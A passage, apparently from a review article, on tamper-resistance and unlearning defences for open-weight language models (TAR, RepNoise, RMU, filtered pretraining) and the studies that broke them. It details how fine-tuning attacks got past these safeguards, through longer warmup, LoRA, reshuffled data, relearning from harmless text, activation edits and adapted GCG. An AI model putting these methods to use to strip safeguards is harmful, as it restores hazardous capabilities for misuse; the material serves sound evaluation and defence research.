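TAR also saves computation by reusing points along each attack. The defender wants the model to resist attacks of every length up to 64 steps, since a real attacker can stop at any time. Running each length separately would take 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 steps, but a single 64-step run passes through the end point of every shorter attack. Tamirisa and colleagues compute the loss at only some of these points, for example every fourth one, and combine the gradients into one update. The points are not independent, because they come from the same run with the same settings.

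The simulated attackers were not very varied. The six used for biosecurity combined three choices of training data with two learning rates, one twice the other. All six updated every weight with the AdamW optimizer, and none used learning-rate warmup.

### Which loss to use in the outer loop

MLAC measures an attack's failure by the attacker's loss. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy of the correct next token, and the outer loop maximizes it. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this with a cap on the loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss was low again in later steps.

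When they instead maximised entropy in the outer loop, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the 64-step run. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. At that maximum, the correct token has a probability of 1 in 128,256, so the attacker's cross-entropy is also about 11.76.

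A loss that explodes in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then falls normally to a low level is a clear case of masking. Since an attacker needs only the final weights, the defence adds only a few steps to the attack, and the resistance ratio is close to 1. Tramèr and colleagues had found something similar in image classifiers trained against single-step attacks. Anyone who tested a language model like this only with very short runs would greatly overestimate its resistance.

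A loss that stays high at all 64 steps is more promising, because the simulated attacker never makes progress. In one test on biology text from outside the training data, the TAR model's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, far longer than the simulated attacks, and stopped falling after about 200. Under attack, the loss of a model trained with LLMU, an ordinary unlearning method, fell to the level associated with recovered knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

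But a flat loss can also be a symptom of masking. For roughly the first 200 steps of that attack, the TAR model's entropy stayed close to its maximum, meaning the model gave almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. An untrained network starts in about the same state, but its loss usually falls quickly early in training as it learns which words are common. Missing biology knowledge is unlikely to explain why a model cannot learn even this much from ordinary text. More probably, the optimizer is stuck in a region where its steps don't help. That could still be genuine resistance if every practical method got stuck in the same way, but 64-step AdamW attacks cannot show whether other methods would.

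The length of the simulated attack also matters. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with inner loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps and attacked each for 1,000 steps. Longer inner loops made the plateau in the attacker's loss higher and longer. They conclude that a defender can increase resistance by using more computing power. This resembles results with images, where training against stronger simulated attacks gave real robustness. However, the experiment varied only the number of steps, so it doesn't show that a longer inner loop also helps against a different optimizer or learning rate.

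### What TAR achieved in its developers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways, for 500 steps each, and averaged the results of each attack over three seeds. The table gives accuracy on the biosecurity questions in WMDP before and after the attacks. It also gives retained accuracy before the attacks, measured on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the biosecurity-related subjects removed. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

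| Version of Llama-3-8B | Retained accuracy | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR, λ₁ = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Full TAR, λ₁ = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping hides the knowledge well, but most of it comes back when someone fine-tunes the model. Adding meta-learning against simulated attacks reduces the average score after attack from 61.6% to 35.2%, about ten points above random guessing. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the meta-learning, since leaving out random mapping changes the score by only 0.3 points.

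The defense also causes a large drop in retained accuracy, from 67.3% to 54.7%. This loss is about 30% of the undefended model's margin over guessing. Reducing λ₁ from 4 to 1 recovers almost eight points of retained accuracy but raises the score after attack by less than five, so developers who care about usefulness might well prefer the weaker setting.

The version without random mapping scores 47.3% before any attack and 35.5% on average afterwards, so fine-tuning it on hazardous biology tends to make it worse at hazardous biology. Image researchers look for this kind of warning sign. The 35.5% average underestimates what an attacker could get from the model, which is at least the 47.3% it scores without fine-tuning.

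The likely reason is that the attacks damage the model as a whole. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when TAR keeps the WMDP score low after an attack, the model's accuracy on other subjects is low too. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model capable is the attacker's problem. That is reasonable if resistance means making it hard to get a model that is both harmful and capable. But honest users' models could break if their training data happened to include text from the blocked subject. Attackers also have reason to look for settings that avoid the damage.

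The biosecurity model can still be fine-tuned on unrelated subjects, at least at a low learning rate. After training on economics text, its score on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only two points. This run used a learning rate one-tenth of the smaller of the two rates in the simulated attacks, so it doesn't show that users can fine-tune the model at more usual rates.

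Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC and SOPHON to Llama-3-8B for comparison. The adapted MLAC model scored 50.6% on the biosecurity questions after attack and had a retained accuracy of 49.1%, both worse than TAR. The adapted SOPHON model's score after attack was 28.3%, lower than TAR's, but its retained accuracy was 27.2%, barely above guessing. The researchers could not get a usable model from SOPHON despite extensive tuning. Both methods were designed for much smaller models, so these results may reflect the difficulty of adapting them as much as their merits.

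TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. For this version, the tamper-resistance loss rewarded the model for still preferring refusals to harmful answers after the attack. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary safety training. Before any fine-tuning, however, jailbreaks succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 14.7% for the ordinary one, and its score in a test of conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

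### How far the resistance extended beyond the simulated attacks

In their own testing, Tamirisa and colleagues found that an attack that fine-tuned on harmless text and biology text in separate stages defeated an earlier version of TAR. The attacked model had an average WMDP score of 58.7%. After they added a 64-step attack of this type to the training, the score fell to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that defenders can patch specific vulnerabilities.

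The patch seems to have helped more widely. The average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Without the two attacks of the new type, it still fell from about 43.8% to 35.7%. The two-stage attacks in the tests also reversed the order used in training, so the model's resistance was not limited to one exact sequence. But before the patch, a fairly simple variation that the developers had not simulated had recovered most of the lost knowledge. Once the model is public, outsiders can look for other such variations, and the developers can no longer add them to the training.

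None of the 26 attacks used a learning rate above the higher of the two in the simulated attacks. Some used optimizers such as stochastic gradient descent at rates chosen for Adam, which are usually far too low for plain gradient descent, so these attacks may hardly have changed the weights. Two others trained only on harmless text. Including such attacks lowers the average, but a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The average of 35.2% is therefore useful for comparing versions of TAR but is a poor guide to the worst case.

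Tamirisa and colleagues note that TAR is weaker against LoRA and against learning rates unlike those used in its training. The only unfamiliar rate they tested was a tenth of the lower training rate, so the weakness presumably appeared there. An attack that succeeds with smaller steps but fails with larger ones would fit the earlier example with one weight.

TAR's weakness to LoRA is the clearest sign of masking in the original results. Full fine-tuning can in principle make any change to the weights that LoRA makes, so when LoRA recovers the knowledge and full fine-tuning doesn't, the optimizer must have missed an available solution. The LoRA attacks worked even at the same learning rates as full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually works best at much higher ones. Tamirisa and colleagues expected that simulating LoRA attacks during training would easily fix the problem, but outside testers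 soon found that other changes to the attack settings also defeated TAR, and its developers narrowed their claims.

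## The re-evaluation of TAR and RepNoise, December 2024 to 2025

For *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the released TAR and RepNoise models again, starting with the developers' own code and settings. The team came from Princeton and Google and included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break the image defences of 2018 and 2020. They chose these two defences because the developers had stated clearly what each one was meant to withstand and when it failed.

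Qi and colleagues judged both defences by their worst case, since an attacker needs only one harmful model and can discard the failures. A worst-case claim can still have limits, and they compare it to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for a language model would name the permitted tools and the budget, and testers would then search all attacks within those limits. The re-evaluation left out other methods, such as deleting parts of the network, because the TAR and RepNoise papers had considered only fine-tuning.

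### Repeating the developers' own attacks

RepNoise's developers always trained the model on the attacker's examples in the same order. Their code also chose the most likely next token when generating answers, so every repeat of an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the released model, settings, data and harmfulness classifier, but shuffled the examples differently in each of five runs. The published scores fell within the range of their results. But at the two higher of the three learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost as high as the undefended Llama-2-7b-chat after the same attack.

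They then repeated three of the TAR developers' attacks on the second public version of the biosecurity model, again with five orderings each. Two of these attacks had originally failed completely, and the third had raised the WMDP score only to about 45%. The published figures were again within the range of the new results, but the best run of each attack passed 60%. The model had scored about 25% before fine-tuning, and undefended Llama-3-8B scores about 71%.

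A defence that fails only some of the time still makes the attacker do more work. If a fraction p of runs succeeds, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average, or five if one in five succeeds, and can use a benchmark to identify the one that worked. Five runs are too few to estimate p well, and their average score can mislead. If four runs score 25% and one scores 65%, the average is 33%, which looks like a fairly successful defence, although the attacker has a model that scores 65%.

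*Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Zhang, 2025), an MIT master's thesis from February 2025, reported the same inconsistency. Zhang attacked TAR with full fine-tuning and with methods that train fewer parameters, and found that the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Zhang also found that models with TAR were harder to tamper with than models without safeguards. These findings are compatible because a defence can make each attempt less likely to succeed without making success impossible.

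### Faults in the attack code

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' custom fine-tuning programs with a standard one from Hugging Face, whose software is widely used to train language models. With the standard program, attacks on RepNoise were more successful and more consistent, and they left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more reliable.

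At least part of the difference for RepNoise probably came from a mistake in the original attack. Programs that process several texts together pad the shorter ones with filler tokens to make them all the same length. The original program trained the model to predict this filler and the question as well as the harmful answer, so some of the training did not help the attacker. The standard program trained on the answers alone. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had found a similar problem with an image defence that looked strong because its designers' attack code barely changed the input.

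Besides changing the training program, Qi and colleagues switched the test from always taking the model's most likely token to sampling tokens at random. The switch probably matters much less than the faulty training, but they did not separate the two effects.

They also found that 75.3% of the questions in the RepNoise test had appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either the defence or the attack, so they built a new attack set of 4,986 examples and a test set of 699 questions that did not overlap with it. Fine-tuning again made the defended and undefended models about equally harmful, so the original overlap does not explain why the defence failed.

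### A gentler start to training

The most informative experiment changed the learning-rate schedule. None of the attacks that TAR simulated during its training used warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of fine-tuning. The developers' tests included an attack with a short warmup followed by a constant rate. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks, including this one, and its results varied widely from run to run. They then made the warmup more than three times as long and let the rate decline gradually afterwards. With no other change, the attack recovered most of the biosecurity score every time. They estimated that it took the same amount of computation as before, about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations.

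When they plotted two of the less reliable attacks, the loss shot up within the first few steps, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) was also extremely large at that point. They suspected that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and so broke the model. If so, an attacker only had to keep the first changes small, which is why they tried the longer warmup. With it, the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

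This was an adaptive attack of the kind Carlini and colleagues had recommended for images. Qi and colleagues worked out how the defence probably stopped the original attack, then changed the part of the attack that the defence seemed to exploit. They changed the warmup and the later decline together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, but the timing of the spike suggests the warmup mattered more.

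Their diagnosis needs some refinement, because all these attacks used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Adam divides out the overall size of the gradient, so a huge gradient on the first step doesn't by itself cause a huge change in the weights. Adam worked well in the earlier example of one steep weight, but a steep direction in a real network usually involves many weights, and moving them all at once by even a normal amount can overshoot badly. Warmup avoids this by keeping the first steps short.

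Adam's running average of squared gradients may also explain why a bad start can spoil hundreds of later steps. At the usual setting, the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step. Suppose one gradient near the start is 1,000 times larger than each one that follows. Adam still divides by the inflated average long afterwards, so its steps are almost 100 times too small after 100 steps and about 40 times too small after 500. The attacker would see the loss stay high because the optimizer was hardly moving the weights. Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

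### How closely this matches exploding gradients

Qi and colleagues cite the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner as a precedent for defences that fail under slightly different attacks, but they do not apply its terms to TAR. TAR only partly resembles the image defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described as having exploding gradients. Those defences ran many computations in sequence, and attackers got round them by approximating the gradient. TAR adds no computations to the model, and the successful attack used the model's true gradients with smaller steps at the start.

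TAR fits the broader definition of gradient masking much better, at least for the attacks that succeeded only with a gentler start. A harmful model existed and an attacker could reach it with the same amount of computation, but the optimizer in the original tests often failed to find it. The closest precedent is the 2017 photograph classifier that had learned to mislead single-step attacks, a weakness exposed by adding a small random first step. In both cases, the misleading loss surface was an unintended result of training that rewarded whatever made the simulated attack fail.

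TAR's training objective makes such an outcome likely. The outer loop raises the model's entropy after a simulated attack, and a model that collapses in the first few steps has very high entropy. Tamirisa and colleagues had already seen a cruder version of the problem with cross-entropy, when the attacker's loss exploded and quickly recovered. Switching to entropy removed the quick recovery, but the model could still rely on an initial explosion as long as the simulated attackers could not recover in time.

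### Two LoRA attacks in an average of 28

Qi and colleagues also confirmed that LoRA largely defeats TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported in the first version of their TAR paper. But the main table in that paper gave only the average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA.

Two successful attacks can raise that average only slightly. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is 27.9%. Someone who reads only that figure would think the model was about three points above guessing, even though an attacker could have brought it close to its undefended score. TAR's average in the first version of the paper was 31.3%.

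The other attacks were also fairly similar to one another. Twenty of the 28, including both LoRA attacks, fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings, and the remaining eight used three other datasets. Adding near-copies of an attack that fails lowers the average without making the defence stronger. For a security claim, Qi and colleagues would give most prominence to the worst result, which here came from LoRA.

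LoRA may have succeeded for much the same reason as a longer warmup, by keeping the early changes to the model's weights small. At the same learning rate, its first steps typically change the weights much less than those of full fine-tuning, which is one reason its best learning rate is usually much higher. No experiment in the re-evaluation tested this explanation. LoRA also differs from full fine-tuning in the directions it can move the weights, which could also have contributed.

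### Signs that the knowledge was still there

Gradient masking explains why some attacks failed, but not how much knowledge the defended model retained. Tests of the first public version of TAR revealed some of that knowledge without any fine-tuning. The usual WMDP test presents a bare question and checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability. Qi and colleagues instead put each question in Llama-3's chat format, let the model answer freely, and had GPT-4o or people identify its choice. The model's score rose from about 25% to over 45%. Even in the original format, adding the token that normally opens a text raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

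Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data. The examples meant to preserve TAR's ordinary abilities contained a significant amount of the biology that the model was supposed to forget, so training had reinforced that knowledge while also trying to remove it. They cleaned the data and trained a second version, which stayed near 25% in all the formats tested. Qi and colleagues used that second version for all their fine-tuning attacks on TAR.

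The second version's low scores still did not mean the knowledge was gone. The developers had divided biology-related text into cellular biology, for the model to forget, and the rest, for it to retain. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned this version only on the text to be retained, with the same gentle start as before, and largely restored its biosecurity score. They argue that if a model has truly lost information, training on data that lacks it should not bring it back.

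The argument is sound, but this dataset is not an ideal test of it, because text about other areas of biology might contain some facts that help with biosecurity questions. Still, it is unlikely that about 42,000 short passages chosen to exclude the target subject taught the model nearly everything it had lost. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

The chemistry and cybersecurity questions in WMDP provide better evidence. Under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's scores on these questions. Biology text contains hardly anything about computer security, so the model must have kept that knowledge but been unable to use it. This version of TAR targeted only biosecurity, so the result shows that the defence also suppressed other subjects. It does not directly prove that the biosecurity knowledge survived, but it makes general suppression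 of the model's abilities more likely than precise deletion. Similar relearning occurs after other unlearning methods.

RepNoise failed a comparable test. Its developers had said that it removed information about harmful representations, so that fine-tuning could not easily recover that information. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. One set of examples trained the model to act as an obedient assistant with a new name. The other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers that earlier researchers had selected because training on them tends to weaken safeguards. Since neither set contained harmful requests, the fine-tuning could not have taught the model what RepNoise was supposed to have removed.

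RepNoise's developers had warned that it might work only against data similar to its training data, and these attacks used data that was not similar. They are therefore weak evidence against the developers' claim that RepNoise resists harmful fine-tuning, a claim the repeated attacks had already undermined. These attacks are stronger evidence against the explanation that RepNoise works by removing information.

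### Damage to other abilities

A defence can also look better than it is if its developers test too few of the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues relied mainly on MMLU, where TAR caused a moderate loss. Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the second version of TAR. Because the model was sensitive to small changes in question format, they tried two formats and reported the results from the more favourable one.

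| Test | What it measures | No defence | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice knowledge | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful and informative answers | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 32.2% |
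| HEx-PHI | Harmful requests answered | 4.3% | 18.8% |

The TAR model's GSM8K score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, a much larger drop than its MMLU result would suggest. This is probably because GSM8K requires several lines of working and a final answer, while MMLU only requires choosing among four letters, which a model can do even when it can't write a coherent sentence. On many GSM8K questions, the TAR model began normally and then produced a jumble of words, code and characters from several languages.

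Cleaning the training data closed the loophole in the question format, but it also made the model much worse at discussing elementary biology. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. They measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for another language model to predict. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first version of TAR and 16.4 for the second, which was trained on the cleaned data.

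The last two rows of the table show that TAR also weakened the model's refusals. This version of TAR was meant only to restrict biosecurity knowledge. Qi and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have made the model forget some of its original safety training. These side effects are a serious objection for a developer even if the resistance is real, because few people would choose a model that cannot do school arithmetic.

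The damage also makes resistance harder to measure. A successful attacker needs a model that is harmful and still capable, but Qi and colleagues scored the fine-tuned TAR models only on WMDP. A score above 60% shows that the model can again answer expert multiple-choice questions, but not that it can write a useful explanation. The recovery in chemistry and cybersecurity suggests that fine-tuning repaired more than one narrow ability, but repeating GSM8K after the attacks would have checked this more directly.

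### The developers' correction

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples, and they found out why they had missed this in their own tests. They had set a different random seed for each run, but a fault in the data-loading software replaced those seeds with a default one, so the orders used in testing were a subset of those used in training. Qi and colleagues had found the same fault and avoided it by shuffling the dataset before loading it.

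This gave TAR an unfair advantage, because the test repeated some of the sequences of examples that the model had been trained to resist. The first 64 steps of a test attack, when the loss spike occurs, could therefore closely match a simulated attack that the defence had already learned to disrupt. Carlini and colleagues had warned against testing an image defence only with the attack used in its training, and TAR's evaluation had come close to doing so by accident.

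After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with the training data in five different orders. In every run, the attacker's loss stayed on its high plateau for about 500 steps and then became much more variable. Nearly all their other attacks were also consistent up to 500 steps. A plateau lasting 1,000 steps is therefore one possible result, and an attacker who reshuffles the data may well see it end sooner.

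Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims accordingly. In the first version of the TAR paper, from August 2024, they wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Most of the 28 attacks in that version lasted 1,000 steps, and some lasted 5,000. In the abstract published at ICLR 2025, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds". The revised biosecurity attacks last 500 steps, and the average score after them rose from 31.3% to 35.2%. The models changed as well as the attacks, so this small rise does not measure the effect of the correction alone.

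The new claim has better support than the old one, but it still depends on which attacks the developers tried. Their revised list includes short warmups and a schedule that repeatedly lowers and resets the learning rate, but not the longer warmup that worked reliably for Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues scored their models only after 1,000 steps, so neither set of scores measures how well TAR withstands the longer warmup within 500 steps. The revised results also average each attack over three seeds, which can again hide a single successful run.

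In the developers' own comparison, the loss of a model with ordinary unlearning fell to the recovery level in fewer than 20 steps. Against the attacks that TAR withstood for 500 steps, its resistance ratio is therefore more than 25, a substantial gain even after the correction. The ratio does not apply to LoRA attacks, which Tamirisa and colleagues still list as a weakness even though the revised tests limit them to 500 steps too. Qi and colleagues accept that both defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, but their experiments do not measure by how much.

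## Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on hazardous questions by uncovering knowledge that is still in the weights or by teaching the model something new. Uncovering knowledge may take only a small change to the weights, and a defence has to stop every practical optimizer from finding that change. Teaching requires text that contains the missing facts and enough training for the model to learn them. Changing the learning rate or warmup cannot supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the training data. Resistance is therefore most likely to be genuine when the model never had the capability.

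A badly chosen attack can still make a model that lacks the relevant knowledge look more resistant than it is. A better optimizer can speed up training, but the attacker still has to teach the model that knowledge.

### A test for hidden knowledge

A tester can check whether a capability is hidden or absent by fine-tuning the model on data that doesn't teach it. If the capability comes back, it was hidden. Qi and colleagues reasoned this way when they restored TAR's biosecurity score by fine-tuning it on text the model was meant to retain.

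Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a stricter version. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would look the same had the fact been different. Suppose the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948, had begun in 1949 instead. After successful unlearning, the weights should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. With Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

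**I(U(θ); Y) = 0**

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect nearly independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on four fifths of the facts and tests it on the rest. The training data doesn't give those answers, so any the model recovers must have been in its weights. As a check, they ran the test on made-up birthdays that the model had never seen. After training on some of the birthdays, it got at most 31.2% of the others right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

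They tried three unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, including RMU, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. After fine-tuning on 628 facts from pretraining, the unlearned models' accuracy on the held-out facts was at least 88% of the original model's after the same fine-tuning. This ratio somewhat overstates recovery, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, a ratio of 38%. A ratio of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is still far above guessing.

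Deeb and Roger prefer this test to counting the steps until knowledge returns, because nobody knows how many steps a model without that knowledge would need to learn it. Step counts are especially misleading for defences designed to slow fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise with a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, accuracy recovered as fully as in the original model.

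A failure to recover the facts is much weaker evidence. The optimizer may have got stuck, which would make masked knowledge look absent. An unlearning method could also hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some would leave the rest hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by making a model suppress some people's birthdays but not others'. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35% to 83%, but Deeb and Roger are unsure how well this applies to more natural cases.

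The made-up birthdays also produced the clearest failure to recover facts. When Deeb and Roger taught the birthdays to a model by fine-tuning and then applied three unlearning methods, recovery stayed below 35% for two of them. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which would make its effects easier to erase. Unlearning tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge learned in pretraining. The test is also hard to apply to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent pieces.

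### How little training brings knowledge back

Fine-tuning on ten examples can restore most of the accuracy a model lost through unlearning. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model, on text that the developers of WMDP had designated safe to retain. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. Ten examples raised the score of the RMU version from 29.9% to 61.6%, and that of a version unlearned with another method, NPO, from 29.5% to 52.7%. A version with ordinary refusal training rose from 27.9% to 57.0%, so unlearning had given little or no more protection than refusal training. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered fully.

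Ten passages on other subjects cannot teach a model expert biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the model. Łucki and colleagues also recovered it without fine-tuning by removing one direction from the RMU model's activations at each layer, which raised the model's score to 64.7%.

Łucki and colleagues also found what looks like the older kind of gradient masking, in a search over prompts. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find text that unlocks a blocked answer, had failed against RMU in earlier tests. They warn that the noise RMU adds to activations can make standard GCG fail. Their adapted version found an opening string that raised the model's multiple-choice score to 53.9%. However, the model's written answers were often wrong with such strings, so recovering the score doesn't always mean the model has recovered the capability.

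In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) graded written answers instead. To distinguish relearning from learning, they made sure the fine-tuning text didn't answer the test questions. For WMDP, they fine-tuned on general paragraphs based on public articles, then had a language model grade answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. Unlearning by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the hazardous text less likely, had reduced the average grade to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. When the unlearning used LoRA, the grade fell from 5.92 to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. The grader judged how good and relevant an answer was, which is less strict than checking it against a known solution.

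A small experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that this works because strengthening one half of a strong association can bring back the other half. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Mark" came after "Anthony", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model always added "Mark" if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

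The fine-tuning text also mattered. Lists of women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, while gibberish did so only 9% of the time. The same model could therefore seem to have hidden knowledge or none, depending on how closely the tester's data related to what the model was supposed to forget.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested 65 models made by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used eleven attacks, some of which changed only the prompt. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. The table shows the best version of several methods, with biosecurity scores from WMDP and a conversation score that reflects fluency as well as knowledge.

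| Method | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after the best tampering attack | Conversation score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

Some of these attacks used hazardous text and could in principle have taught the models something new. But a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is far too much to be new learning. TAR was the exception, though it could barely hold a conversation. Sixteen steps is far fewer than the 500 that TAR withstood in its developers' own tests, so this result is little evidence about longer attacks.

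Che and colleagues also propose tampering as a way to find out what a model can do, even if its weights will stay private. Testers normally search for prompts that bring out a dangerous capability, and they can easily miss one that works. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat secret attacks by the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. So if brief fine-tuning can't bring out a capability, prompts usually can't either, though this inference is unsafe for a model that masks gradients.

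### Models that never read the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge of biological threats out of their models from the start by filtering related text from the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they used a language model to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier decides which of the others to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. Neither version noticeably harmed unrelated abilities.

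O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology text related to threats. They did this twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking (listed as representation rerouting in the table above). They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pretraining.

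In their most informative experiment, they fine-tuned both groups of models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly restored the biology scores of the models with circuit breaking but left those of the filtered models unchanged. Because the same settings worked on the first group, a faulty attack is unlikely to explain the second group's flat scores. The result is therefore better evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge than a failed attack alone would be.

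Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could rise well above the 25% expected by chance without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a subset of questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and a format that never shows the options together. Even so, fine-tuning on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A higher score after fine-tuning on unrelated data is therefore not always proof of hidden knowledge.

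The search for a better attack was less thorough. All four runs used the same learning rate, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues expect other attacks to do better, so 10,000 steps is not a reliable estimate of the minimum training an attacker would need.

Filtered models can also still use knowledge supplied in a prompt. When a prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, and combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no defence withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts that contained the answer. A person who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits how much extra help the model gives.

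Filtering seems to work best for technical knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It does much less to prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, which require little specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt to filter data for gpt-oss was ineffective.

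### Whether thousands of steps are expensive

O'Brien and colleagues raise the main objection to their own result, that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can continue for thousands more at little extra cost. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of a few dollars an hour per processor.

O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder for attackers to obtain than computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. This makes absent knowledge harder to restore than hidden knowledge, which Łucki and colleagues recovered with ten harmless passages. But the barrier may not last, because once one person pays for a dataset, everyone else can copy it. O'Brien and colleagues also note that nobody yet understands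 well how the effort put into such a dataset affects an attack's success.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a model harder to teach a subject than a model that merely lacks knowledge of it. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and ordinary training leaves out the highest-ranked ones, which make up 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the excluded text, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The ordinary steps in between help to preserve its other abilities.

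To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tune each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research. They count the tokens it needs to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model pretrained without any filtering. Then

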